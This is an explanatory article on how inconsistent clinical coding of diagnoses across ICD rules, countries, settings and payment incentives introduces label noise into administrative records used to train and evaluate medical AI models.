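# Inconsistent Clinical Coding as a Limit on Medical AI Trained on Administrative Records

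## How does an illness become a diagnosis code, and why do AI systems learn from the codes?

Clinical coding turns a patient's medical record into a short list of standard codes, mostly for diagnoses. Hospitals do it because insurers and governments base payments on the codes and health statistics depend on them. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue that the World Health Organization publishes and many countries adapt. The resulting coded summary of a visit or hospital stay is called an administrative record.

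Developers of medical AI also use these records as training data. Some models learn to assign the codes, and others learn to forecast illness from the codes a patient has accumulated over the years. But two coders who read the same record often list different codes, so the models learn from labels that are partly wrong, and researchers often grade them against labels with the same faults. A single hospital stay includes most of the steps where these differences arise.

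### From the ward to the code list

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man falls off a stepladder and cannot stand up. An X-ray at a US hospital shows a break near the top of his right thigh bone, with the pieces out of line. The admitting physician writes this down and adds that he has high blood pressure and diet-controlled type 2 diabetes. The next day a surgeon fixes the bone with a metal nail. Two days later the laboratory reports a haemoglobin level far below normal. The physician orders a transfusion and a repeat blood count, and writes only "Hb 7.1, transfuse two units".

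What happens next follows the order that Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, describe for US hospitals. When the patient leaves, the attending physician writes a discharge summary, which sets out the diagnoses and the treatment. Here it mentions the fracture, the operation, the blood pressure and the diabetes. Then a coder, who has never met the patient, opens the file and assigns the codes, usually with software that searches the catalogue and suggests candidates. (In some countries the physician does this job.)

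Under Australian competency guidelines, a beginner should code at least five records an hour with 85% accuracy, but coders usually complete three or four, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (Kaur, Ginige and Obst, 2021).

The coder in this example follows the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), published by two federal agencies: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance for older Americans, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). She looks up each term in an alphabetical index and then checks the code in the Tabular List, which holds the full codes and the notes on their use. She codes the fracture, the blood pressure and the diabetes without difficulty.

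A low haemoglobin is a laboratory value, and the coder may not turn it into a diagnosis on her own. A code requires the physician's statement that the patient has the condition, and that statement is enough, whatever clinical criteria the physician used. But when a physician has treated an abnormal result, the guidelines allow the coder to ask whether it should be added to the list of diagnoses. This patient received a transfusion, so the coder sends a query. The physician replies "acute blood loss anaemia", and she adds the code for it.

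If she had been in a hurry, or if the physician had never answered, the list would have gone out without the anaemia. It would still have been correct under the rules, because nobody had named the condition, even though the patient had it.

Leaving aside codes for the operation and for circumstances such as the fall, the final list has four entries:

- S72.141A, the hip fracture
- D62, anaemia after acute blood loss
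- I10, high blood pressure
- E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications

The fracture is the principal diagnosis, which CMS and NCHS define as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission. The other three are secondary diagnoses, meaning any other conditions coded for the same stay. Secondary diagnoses have their own coding rules, and so do uncertain diagnoses, which a physician qualifies with a word such as "probable".

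### From the code list to the payment

Software then sorts the stay into a payment group, a class of cases with one payment rate based on the resources such patients need on average. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, counts 768 groups in the US Medicare system for the financial year 2027. CMS's *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS-DRGs), Version 43.1* (2026) explains that the principal diagnosis first determines a broad category. The operation, the patient's details and certain secondary diagnoses then determine the group. These secondary diagnoses are on an official list of complications and comorbidities (CC) or a shorter list of major ones (MCC).

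AAPC, a coders' association, lists three groups for an operation like this one: 480 with an MCC, 481 with a CC and 482 with neither. High blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes are on neither list. *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a reference page from the software vendor RapidClaims, classes anaemia after acute blood loss as a CC. The answer to one question has therefore moved the stay from group 482 to group 481, which pays more.

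Hospitals have more reason to look for some diagnoses than others, and those reasons change. AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) reports that CMS removed ten codes for homelessness and poor housing from the CC list for fiscal year 2027. Those codes may well become rarer in American records from October 2026, even if just as many patients are homeless.

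### Reading one code

In the US version, ICD-10-CM, a diagnosis code has three to seven characters. The first three name a category, and each further character narrows it. The code for the hip fracture builds up like this:

| Code so far | What it means |
|---|---|
| S72 | Fracture of the femur (the thigh bone) |
| S72.1 | Pertrochanteric: in the region of the two bony knobs below the hip joint |
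| S72.14 | Intertrochanteric: between those knobs |
| S72.141 | Displaced (the pieces are out of line), right side |
| S72.141A | First phase of treatment, closed fracture (the bone has not broken the skin) |

Only the full seven-character code is valid on a bill. CMS lists 96 codes for intertrochanteric fractures alone, because the sixth character has six possible values and the seventh has sixteen. The US version has about 70,000 diagnosis codes, by Kaur and colleagues' count, compared with roughly 17,000 disease codes in the Australian version.

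A coder must fill in some of that detail even when nobody recorded it. If nobody wrote down whether the fracture was displaced, she must choose "displaced", and if nobody wrote down whether it was open or closed, she must choose "closed". RapidClaims' *S72.144 Nondisplaced intertrochanteric fracture of right femur* reproduces the official notes that contain both defaults. The same seven-character code can therefore reflect either a physician's observation or a default.

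Coding rules also differ between countries. Kaur and colleagues give the example of fluid on the lungs, which American coders file under J81, a lung code. Australian coders must use a heart code, I50.1 (left ventricular failure), when the record lists "acute pulmonary oedema" without a cause. A model trained on one country's records would assign the wrong code in the other, even from identical notes.

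### Why developers use these records

AI systems learn from diagnosis codes mainly because hospitals have already done the labelling. To teach a model to recognise diagnoses in text, a developer needs many records, each with a list of the correct diagnoses. Hospitals produce these pairs every day and pay for them from the billing budget. Kaur and colleagues cite an estimate of 25 billion dollars a year for coding and correcting codes in the United States. Gan and colleagues give the same figure for errors and quality improvement alone, so it is rough at best, but no model developer could spend anything close to it.

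Most research on coding models uses MIMIC, a family of public collections of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, mainly of intensive care and emergency patients. The latest version, MIMIC-IV, covers 331,675 admissions, while the two other public collections that Gan and colleagues mention have 978 and 1,000. The labels in MIMIC are the codes from the hospital's administrative record, including any faults they had there.

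If experts recoded all of MIMIC-IV at four records an hour, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or some 46 years for one full-time coder. That estimate is probably too low, because intensive care records are long.

Developers use coded records in two different ways. A coding model produces a code list from the text of a hospital stay, and the recorded codes serve as its answer key. A prediction model takes codes as its input. It might use ten years of a patient's code lists to estimate the chance of heart failure in the next twelve months, and the heart failure it learns to predict is often just a code in a later record.

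What counts as a mistake depends on the model's purpose. A coding model that leaves out the anaemia because the hospital's coders usually do has at least imitated them faithfully, which might satisfy a billing department. But a prediction model that takes the missing code to mean the patient does not have anaemia is wrong.

### How a coding model learns, and how researchers score it

The usual design treats coding as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each code in the model's catalogue, which can contain thousands. The model uses the discharge summary to assign each code a probability *p*. During training, the penalty for each code is −ln *p* if the coder listed it and −ln(1 − *p*) if she did not. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of hospital stays.

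Suppose the model gives the anaemia code, D62, a probability of 0.9. If D62 is on the recorded list, the penalty is about 0.11. If the query never went out and D62 is absent, the penalty is about 2.30, roughly 22 times as large, even though the patient is the same and the notes are nearly identical. Training counts every code missing from the list as a "no", and nothing in the data shows whether the patient did not have the condition or nobody wrote it down.

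After training, a threshold turns probabilities into a code list. Many studies simply use 0.5, Gan and colleagues note, without giving a reason. Here is what a model might produce for the man with the broken hip, with its six most probable codes in order:

| Rank | Code | Condition | Probability | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S72.141A | Hip fracture | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | I10 | High blood pressure | 0.91 | Yes |
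| 3 | N17.9 | Acute kidney failure | 0.74 | No |
| 4 | D62 | Anaemia after blood loss | 0.66 | Yes |
| 5 | I48.91 | Atrial fibrillation | 0.55 | No |
| 6 | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes | 0.31 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.5 the model predicts the first five codes. Three of them are among the four recorded codes. The usual measures follow from those counts:

- **Precision** is the share of predicted codes that are right: 3/5 = 0.60.
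- **Recall** is the share of right codes that the model predicted: 3/4 = 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. It stays low if either one is low.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of codes the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct codes in both together: 3/6 = 0.50.

For any pair of lists, Jaccard similarity is lower than F1 unless the lists match perfectly or share nothing, in which case the two are equal. A Jaccard score from one study therefore can't be compared directly with an F1 score from another. All four measures also give no credit for near misses. If a model predicts a fracture of the left hip instead of the right, it has made two errors, one extra code and one missing code, the same as if it had predicted a stroke instead of the fracture.

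Average precision needs no threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a correct code appears. Here the correct codes are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, where the precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, so the average precision is 0.85. Gan and colleagues explain average precision using the same calculation for one code across many stays, ranked by probability.

Researchers average F1 over a test set in two ways. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the separate scores for each code, so a code with five cases counts as much as one with five thousand. The two scores can differ widely because the 50 most frequent codes make up about a third of all code entries in MIMIC-III, the previous version of the collection.

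All these numbers measure agreement with the recorded list. If the coder had never asked her question, D62 would not be on that list, and the same five predictions would have an F1 of 0.50 instead of 0.67.

### Noise in the labels

Label noise is any difference between the recorded codes and the codes that a correct reading of the record would support. The harm it does depends heavily on whether the differences follow a pattern.

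Random errors do not depend on the patient, the text or the place. If a coder types S72.142A by mistake, the record wrongly shows a fracture of the left hip. Nothing in the notes predicts this mistake, so a model cannot learn to repeat it.

Systematic noise follows a pattern that a model can learn. If a hospital's coders skip the query and add D62 whenever haemoglobin drops after an operation, they break the rule on laboratory values consistently, and a model trained on that hospital's records will learn the shortcut as if it were the rule. Hospitals can also differ without breaking the rules. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, coders leave out old, resolved conditions that have no bearing on the stay unless hospital policy requires them.

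Undercoding means leaving out a code that the record supports. Suppose the discharge summary had not mentioned the diabetes, which appeared only in the admission note and on the nurses' blood sugar charts. A coder who read only the summary would have left out the diabetes code, E11.9. Undercoding can be random, as when a tired coder overlooks a line, or systematic, as when a whole department works from summaries and misses the same kinds of conditions every time.

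## How are uncertain diagnoses coded?

Patients often leave hospital without a confirmed diagnosis. The physician writes "probable pneumonia" or "suspected stroke", and the coder must either code the disease, which the patient may not have, or code only the symptom, which leaves out what the physician suspected and treated. The rules for this choice differ between countries, and in the United States they also differ between hospital wards and clinics.

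### The American rule depends on the setting

For inpatients, CMS and NCHS tell coders to treat a diagnosis "as if it existed or was established" if it is still described at discharge with a term such as "probable", "suspected", "likely", "possible" or "still to be ruled out". This instruction appears in the guidelines for fiscal year 2027, in Section II.H for the principal diagnosis and in Section III.C for secondary diagnoses.

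The official reason is that a suspected condition calls for much the same tests, follow-up plans and first treatment as a proven one. *Coding rules for uncertain and “ruled out” diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues, 2024), a review of national rules, notes that the hospital can also collect payment for that care even when a definitive test result is missing. The code is a reasonable measure of the work the hospital did but a weaker guide to whether the patient had pneumonia.

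Under Section IV.H, coders must leave out an outpatient's "probable" or "suspected" disease, which the inpatient rule would require them to code. They instead code whatever is certain about the visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. A woman with a cough and probable pneumonia therefore gets a pneumonia code if the hospital admits her and a cough code if the emergency department sends her home, even if the same physician writes the same sentence.

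Both rules can apply to a single stay. In RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, Erica Remer, an emergency physician and coding consultant, explains that the hospital's bill follows the inpatient rule but the physician's own bill does not. She advises physicians to write phrases like "chest pain, likely acute gastritis", from which the hospital's coder lists gastritis and the physician's coder lists chest pain. A developer who pools the two kinds of bill gets both codes for the same stay.

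HIV, Zika, novel influenza and COVID-19 are exceptions to the inpatient rule. If an inpatient's final diagnosis is "rule out COVID-19", the coder records symptoms such as cough and fever instead of the disease.

### What other countries do

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the opposite default. Atolagbe and colleagues report that, under its ICD-10 manual, coders replace a suspected disease with the symptom, finding or problem that led to the care. The one exception is the main condition, WHO's counterpart to the principal diagnosis. If it is still only suspected at the end of the stay and no further information is available, the coder treats it as established. "Suspected acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) gets the code K81.0 as the main condition, but not as a secondary diagnosis.

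South African coders do not have that exception. They code only the symptoms, whatever treatment the patient received, because under the national standards a word like "probable" means that real doubt remained. American coders would code the disease given the same word and treatment. Thailand's rule is close to South Africa's. The Thai health ministry calls writing "rule out" in a diagnosis a common mistake and wants the sign or symptom coded, even when test results are pending or the patient has moved to another hospital.

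In Australia, coding depends on how many conditions the physician suspects. The coder codes a single suspected condition as if it were confirmed. If there are several, she codes the symptoms instead, or all the suspected conditions if no symptoms were documented. The Australian standards give the example of a patient with shortness of breath and wheezing who is discharged with a diagnosis of "?asthma ?bronchiectasis". An Australian coder would code only the two symptoms, while an American inpatient coder would code both diseases, because Section II.D extends the "as if confirmed" treatment to diagnoses that a physician offers as alternatives.

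Atolagbe and colleagues took the Australian rule from the twelfth edition of the standards. Australia moved to the thirteenth in July 2025, while New Zealand, which uses the same standards, has been on the twelfth since 2023, according to *Data classification and clinical coding*, a New Zealand guidance page. *ACS Chronicle First Edition to Thirteenth Edition* (2025), from IHACPA, the Australian agency that publishes the standards, still lists the standard on suspected conditions.

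Canadian coders code an unconfirmed final diagnosis as if it were established, but put the letter Q, for "query", in front of the code. "Query peptic ulcer" becomes (Q) K27.9. When the physician names two or more unconfirmed diagnoses, the coder records the first as the main problem, with its Q. The same rule applies to hospital stays and emergency visits. Suspected sepsis in a newborn is an exception. The coder must check with the physician, because a hospital is unlikely to send a baby home without determining whether it has sepsis.

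Coders in England must first ask the consultant in charge about an uncertain diagnosis. If they can't get an answer, they go by the wording. They code a diagnosis described as "probable" or "presumed", a "working diagnosis", or one marked "treat as". They take "likely" as a sign that the physician was still weighing several explanations, so they code the symptom instead. In the national standards' own examples, "probable myocardial infarction" gets the code for a heart attack, and "abdominal pain – likely appendicitis" gets the code for abdominal pain. Atolagbe and colleagues call this distinction "inexplicable", and probably few physicians choose between "probable" and "likely" with the coding standards in mind.

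### One sentence under eight sets of rules

The table applies each rule to a discharge summary that ends with "Cough, probable pneumonia". In this example, the pneumonia was the reason for the stay, and nobody is available to clarify the diagnosis. For the American outpatient rule, the same words come from a clinic visit. Where the coder lists pneumonia, she leaves out the cough because it is a normal symptom of the disease.

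| Rules | Code | What would change the code |
|---|---|---|
| WHO (ICD-10) | J18.9, pneumonia | Cough (R05), if the pneumonia were a secondary diagnosis |
| United States, inpatient | J18.9, pneumonia | Neither "likely" nor "possible" would change it |
| United States, outpatient | R05.9, cough | Pneumonia, if the physician stated it as definite |
| South Africa | R05, cough | Pneumonia, if the physician stated it as definite |
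| Thailand | R05, cough | Pneumonia, if the physician stated it as definite |
| Australia | J18.9, pneumonia | Cough, if the physician also suspected a second condition |
| Canada | (Q) J18.9, pneumonia with a query flag | No Q, if the physician stated it as definite |
| England | J18.9, pneumonia | Cough, if the physician had written "likely" |

The sentence uses "probable" because with "suspected" the English row would have no definite answer. "Suspected" is in neither of the English lists that Atolagbe and colleagues quote, so the coder would have to decide which list it resembles.

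Coders following five of the eight rule sets assign a pneumonia code, and those following the other three assign a cough code. None of these labels is wrong under the previous section's definition of label noise. The differences become a problem when a developer combines records from several settings or moves a model from one to another. A coding model trained on MIMIC learns from American hospital stays, where "probable pneumonia" should be coded as pneumonia. The same prediction breaks the local rule in an American clinic or a South African hospital.

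A coding model can handle this if the developer labels each text with its country and setting. That doesn't help a prediction model, which gets the codes without the text. In American inpatient data, J18.9 may mean that an X-ray confirmed pneumonia or only that the physician thought it possible. In outpatient data, suspected cases have the same cough code as patients in whom nobody suspected pneumonia.

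In American hospital claims, most diagnoses carry a marker that shows whether the condition was present on admission, not whether it was confirmed. Coders enter "Y" for a proven pneumonia that began at home. CMS and NCHS instruct them to enter "Y" also for a diagnosis that is still only suspected at discharge, if it is based on symptoms or findings that were present on admission.

### How often is a suspected diagnosis right?

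Canada's Q prefix, which marks a diagnosis as uncertain, lets researchers check such diagnoses against later findings. Yu, Quan and colleagues (2017), in *Moderate sensitivity and high specificity of emergency department administrative data*, studied 417 patients in Alberta who had come to an emergency department with sudden, mild neurological symptoms and might have had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that passes without lasting symptoms. They compared the emergency department's codes with the diagnosis a stroke neurologist had reached by 90 days, after all tests and follow-up.

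They report results for TIA codes in the main position, first without the flagged codes and then with them. Subtracting one from the other isolates the flagged group:

| TIA code in the main position | Patients | TIA confirmed at 90 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Q | 79 | 52 | 66% |
| With Q | 43 | 20 | 47% |
| Both together | 122 | 72 | 59% |

Fewer than half of the suspected cases were confirmed, compared with two-thirds of those coded without a query. The samples were small, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 38 percentage points. The patients were also unusual, because they came from two studies that deliberately recruited people whose symptoms might have another cause, and most were treated at one specialist stroke centre. TIA is also hard to diagnose. When a second neurologist reread 30 of the charts, the two neurologists agreed on whether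 the patient had had a TIA in only 77% of them. For these reasons, I would not assume that the 47% figure applies to pneumonia.

Under the American inpatient rule, these same 122 patients would all have TIA codes, with nothing to distinguish the suspected cases, and the codes would be right 59% of the time. Under the American outpatient rule, the 43 suspected cases would have symptom codes instead, so the TIA count would miss the 20 real TIAs among them. The flag lets a developer choose whether to include the suspected cases. Leaving them out raises precision from 59% to 66% but lowers recall from 50% to 36% of the 145 patients who turned out to have had a TIA.

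The flag was less useful in Ontario. In *Accuracy of health administrative data to identify cases*, Savage, Rosella and colleagues (2018) compared diagnosis codes for hepatitis A, malaria and enteric fever (typhoid and paratyphoid) with laboratory-confirmed cases reported to public health. Excluding records with a Q improved precision only slightly. This was to be expected for hepatitis A and enteric fever, because the researchers applied the Q filter only to hospital and emergency records, and nearly all the false positives also had codes from physicians' payment claims, which use an older coding system. Malaria was a fairer test because only about half of its false positives had such claims, but the gain was small there too.

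Savage and colleagues found that the flag is stored in a separate data field from the diagnosis code. A developer who copies only the code column therefore loses the flag, perhaps without noticing, and the Canadian data then resemble American inpatient data.

### The physician's choice of words

Even under one rule, two physicians with the same degree of doubt can produce different codes. The American guidelines end their list of uncertain terms with "other similar terms", and coders may decide what counts as similar. The list of accepted terms at the hospital where Remer worked as an adviser did not include "concern for". In 2018 *Coding Clinic*, the American Hospital Association's official advice on coding, accepted the phrase as a statement of uncertainty. It had ruled in 2014 that "evidence of" does not express uncertainty, RACmonitor reports.

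On a ward, "concern for pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia" both lead to a pneumonia code. In a clinic, the first leads to a cough code and the second to a pneumonia code. The date also matters, because "compatible with" and "consistent with" joined the official American list only in October 2019, according to Atolagbe and colleagues. A collection that spans several years can therefore contain the same phrase coded under different rules.

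The inpatient rule covers diagnoses that are still uncertain "at the time of discharge", ideally as documented in the discharge summary. But physicians often finish the summary late and coders like to start early, so by tradition coders also accept the last progress note. Suppose that note says "suspected pneumonia" but the summary doesn't mention pneumonia. By the time the summary arrives, the coder may already have sent the bill with J18.9 on it. An auditor who reads the summary could fairly remove the code. If a coding model is given only discharge summaries, this patient's pneumonia label will be paired with text that never mentions pneumonia.

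When the wording is unclear, the coder is supposed to send the physician a query, like the one about the anaemia in the hip fracture case. AHIMA, the American association for health information professionals, also advises a query when the record contains evidence for a more specific or more severe diagnosis than the physician wrote down. In Western Australia, guidance from Fiona Stanley Hospital requires a query when the notes are ambiguous, conflicting, illegible or not specific enough, and forbids coders to presume a condition the documentation does not support. A clear answer may remove the uncertainty. Without one, the coder applies the national rule, so the label can depend on whether a busy physician replied.

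### Diagnoses that tests have excluded

A disease that the physician has ruled out differs from one still "to be ruled out", though the phrases are easy to confuse. Remer's list of uncertain terms includes "ruled out" next to "yet to be ruled out", presumably a slip for "rule out". For an American inpatient, whether the physician writes "rule out" or "ruled out" can determine whether pneumonia is coded.

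WHO's ICD-10 has a group of codes, Z03, for patients observed in hospital for a suspected disease they turned out not to have. Under WHO's rule, coders record "ruled out myocardial infarction" as Z03.4, observation for a suspected heart attack. English coders would list unspecified chest pain for that patient, followed by a code for acute heart disease if appropriate. The American version leaves out Z03.4 and most other general Z03 codes, but has separate codes for newborns and for some suspected problems in pregnancy.

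Other countries keep the Z03 codes but restrict their use. Australian coders use them only for patients without related symptoms. Canadian coders use them only if the patient needs no further investigation and nobody has found another underlying condition. So in most of these systems, a patient who spent two days under observation for a suspected heart attack and a patient with unexplained chest pain can receive the same symptom code.

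### What ICD-11 would change

The eleventh revision, ICD-11, lets a coder attach extra codes to a diagnosis, which WHO calls postcoordination. Two of these codes describe certainty. XY7Z marks a "provisional diagnosis", and XY75 marks a "differential diagnosis", a term physicians use for a list of competing explanations. Suspected acute cholecystitis could be coded as DC12.0Z&XY7Z, where DC12.0Z is the disease and XY7Z marks it as provisional. This would give every country something like Canada's Q, and would also distinguish a leading suspicion from one of several candidates.

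Ruled-out diseases also get more precise codes. If a hospital admits a patient with a suspected blood clot in the right leg and rules it out, the coder can write QA02.Y/BD71.4&XK9K. The first part means tests excluded a suspected condition, the second names the clot, and the third gives the side. A developer would have to read the whole string, because a program that searched only for BD71.4 would count this patient as having a clot.

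WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) doesn't fully explain how to code uncertain diagnoses. It keeps the old rule that coders treat a suspected main condition as established. Atolagbe and colleagues found no instruction for uncertain secondary diagnoses, even though secondary diagnoses make up most of a typical code list. The guide also doesn't define "provisional" or "differential". The reviewers suggest using XY75 for terms that imply a low probability, such as "possible" or "consider", but until WHO decides, two countries could code the same word differently.

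They also say the guide should settle whether to code a diagnosis that has been ruled out. For example, a patient arrives with chest pain and breathlessness, a scan rules out a clot in the lung, and the physicians later find an inflamed heart lining. The coder needs to know whether to list only the inflammation or the suspected clot as well.

WHO also asks physicians to record the symptom instead of a "possible" or "suspected" disease. If they did this consistently, coders would rarely have an uncertain diagnosis to flag, and the physician's suspicion would be missing from the text too.

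It is unclear how reliably coders would use the certainty codes. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a pilot in 59 Chinese hospitals that included a coding exam. Accuracy was 92.2% when only the main code counted and 82.9% when the added codes counted too. The exam covered ICD-11 coding in general, so the drop is only weak evidence about certainty codes. Atolagbe and colleagues also expect some coders to skip uncertain diagnoses that do not affect payment.

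Most of this will affect only future records. The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) has frozen its national version of ICD-10 while it assesses whether ICD-11 is ready for use in Canada, according to CIHI's *Urgent/emergent request for changes to ICD-10-CA*. American hospitals will use ICD-10-CM, which has no certainty flag, until at least the end of September 2027. A new flag also won't identify uncertain diagnoses in the millions of stays already coded unless someone reviews the notes.

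## Which secondary diagnoses are recorded, and which are left out?

Undisputed diagnoses can also be missing from the administrative record. Suppose the man with the broken hip also has cataracts, one low potassium result and a bowel cancer that surgeons removed twelve years ago. His coder has to decide which to list as secondary diagnoses. Her decision depends on the national rules, but also on how many codes the system accepts, how much time she has and how the hospital gets paid.

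### The American test

CMS and NCHS tell coders to report an additional diagnosis if it is clinically significant and requires clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. A daily blood pressure tablet counts as treatment, and a nurse's blood sugar checks count as monitoring.

The guidelines also quote the broader federal definition from 1985 that this test interprets. It covers "all conditions that coexist at the time of admission" and excludes only diagnoses from an earlier episode that have no bearing on the current stay. Read literally, it would include the cataracts, which the five-part test would leave out. The guidelines also instruct coders to "ordinarily" code any diagnosis that the physician puts in the final diagnostic statement, such as the discharge summary, so the cataracts may well get a code if the physician mentions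 them there.

Here is how the rules apply to this patient:

| Condition | What the notes show | Does the coder list it? |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | A daily tablet | Yes, because it required treatment |
| Type 2 diabetes | Regular blood sugar checks | Yes, because it required monitoring |
| Low potassium | One abnormal result, with no comment | No, but if the physician treated it, she may ask |
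| Cataracts | A line in the admission note, no care | Probably not, unless the discharge summary lists them |
| Bowel cancer, removed twelve years ago | A line in the medical history | Only if hospital policy requires it, or as a "history of" code if it affected his care |

The first two rows are easy, but the others depend on what the physician wrote, whether the coder asked the physician and what the hospital's policy is. The test itself is also open to interpretation, because the guidelines set no minimum for "clinical evaluation" or "monitoring". If a physician listens to a known heart murmur and writes "unchanged", one coder could reasonably call that an evaluation and another a routine examination.

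Outpatient coders can use some evidence that inpatient coders can't. When a patient comes in only for a scan and the radiologist's report names gallstones, the outpatient coder lists gallstones. If the same scan happens during a hospital stay, the coder must wait for the physician to indicate that the finding matters. A developer who combines both kinds of record will see more incidental findings among outpatients, even if such findings are no more common there.

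### How many codes fit on the record

Before any coder applies such a test, the database may limit how many diagnoses can be recorded. Otero Varela, Doktorchik and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features*, surveyed coding experts and officials in 26 countries about the maximum number of diagnoses per hospital record. Of the 22 countries whose representatives answered, five allowed no more than 15, five allowed 16 to 30, six had a higher limit and six had no limit. Mauritius, Uruguay and India were among those that allowed at most six.

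Even the experts were unsure about their own systems. The four British respondents gave three different answers, all higher than Scotland's limit of six.

Clifton, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Importance of Variation in Diagnostic Coding Among the Three Countries*, examined how that limit affects research data. They used UK Biobank, a study that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed them largely through their hospital records. English hospitals can record up to 20 diagnoses for each episode of care and Welsh hospitals up to 14. In England, 19.2% of all diagnoses were recorded after the sixth position, the last one available in a Scottish record.

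But 37% of Scottish episodes had only one code, compared with about 23% in England and Wales. The six-code limit can't explain this difference, because a record with one code still had five empty spaces. Either Scottish coders also listed fewer conditions for other reasons, or the hospitals treated different kinds of patients.

The effect was large for diseases that rarely cause an admission by themselves. After adjustment for known risk factors, Scottish volunteers appeared to develop type 2 diabetes at 0.49 times the English rate and Parkinson's disease at 0.62 times. The ratio for dementia was 0.88. Scottish hospitals recorded dementia as the main diagnosis more often, which may have made it less likely to be left out in favor of other diagnoses.

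Scots are very unlikely to have half as much diabetes as the English. Diabetes appeared in the death records of 0.9% of the Scottish volunteers and only 0.4% of the English ones, the reverse of the pattern in the hospital data. Clifton and colleagues also cite national figures in which diabetes is about equally common in the two countries. Another team had found that heart failure is less common in urban Scotland and attributed this to easier access to health services. Clifton and colleagues suggest that coding may explain that finding. They accept that differences in care could account for part of the gap.

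Records with room for more diagnoses do not always contain more. *International prevalence of adverse drug events in hospitals* (Stausberg, 2014) compared harm from medicines in English, German and American hospital data for 2006. The English data allowed up to 20 diagnoses per record, the German data 90 and the American data 15. Yet the average American record had about 35% more secondary diagnoses than the average German record, and the average English record had about 42% fewer. The American patients were probably not sicker than the German patients, since they were younger and their stays were three days shorter on average.

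To make the countries comparable, Stausberg multiplied the English rate of drug harm by 1.71 and the American rate by 0.74, and also adjusted for differences such as age and surgery. These corrections reduced the American rate from about three times the English one (7.3% against 2.3% of stays) to less than twice as high (5.64% against 3.22%). The multiplication assumes that a country with 40% fewer codes misses 40% of every condition. This is unlikely, because coders short of space or time presumably leave out cataracts before they leave out a severe drug reaction.

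### One country, one set of rules

Canadian provinces share a national coding standard and a limit of 25 diagnoses per stay, but *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* (Walker, Hennessy and colleagues, 2012) reports an average of 3.33 codes per hospital visit in Alberta and 2.06 in Newfoundland between 1998 and 2005.

Most of the extra codes in Alberta seem to have been for less serious conditions. Walker and colleagues also counted the stays with at least one of 17 major chronic diseases, such as heart failure or cancer. In the year before each province adopted ICD-10, these made up 31.7% of stays in Alberta and 29.0% in Newfoundland, a small difference for provinces whose code counts differ by more than 60%.

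Alberta gave its coders 30 minutes per chart. When the province introduced ICD-10, managers told coders to concentrate on common conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. For a model trained on those records, a missing code for a minor condition is therefore very weak evidence that the patient didn't have it.

For *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* (2010), Hennessy, Quan and colleagues followed 59 coders at four hospitals in Calgary, Alberta, for five years. The average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 to 3.9, while the number of records rose 48%, from 69,613 to 102,842 a year. Multiplying the two shows that the total number of codes rose only 11%, from about 362,000 to 401,000 a year. Workload is an obvious explanation, although the instruction to focus on common conditions dates from the start of the same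 period.

Hennessy and colleagues also checked whether the number of diagnoses listed per record varied with the type of coder. Those who had coded the most records averaged 4.2 and the others 4.3. Full-time coders averaged 4.4 and part-time coders 4.0. The averages differed more between hospitals, from 3.8 or 3.9 at three of them to 5.0 at the specialist referral hospital. The referral hospital's patients were probably sicker, but even for uncomplicated diabetes the averages were 6.8 there and 4.4 elsewhere.

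These coders had similar training, worked under one management and rotated between the hospitals, which should make them unusually consistent. The study also compared groups rather than individuals, so it could miss large differences between two full-time coders if their habits averaged out within the group. The next section covers how often two coders list the same secondary diagnoses for the same record.

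### What a diagnosis is worth

Walker and colleagues suggest that funding may explain part of the difference between provinces. Some provinces used diagnosis codes to divide money among hospitals, while others used only the age and sex of the population, so hospitals there received no extra money for recording more codes.

American hospitals often do gain financially from recording secondary diagnoses. The anaemia code D62 moved the hip fracture patient into a better-paid group, and it can do the same for a woman who has lost blood in childbirth. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, tracked this code in maternity claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which pay the bills and so have an interest in the result. "Coding intensity" is the industry's term for the number or severity of diagnoses that coders report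 for similar patients.

They divided hospitals by how fast their use of the code had grown between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025:

| Hospitals, by growth in anaemia coding | Anaemia code, 2022 | Anaemia code, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% or less | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing group, coded anaemia rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4 points. The number of anaemic mothers is unlikely to have tripled in three years at these hospitals while hardly changing at the others.

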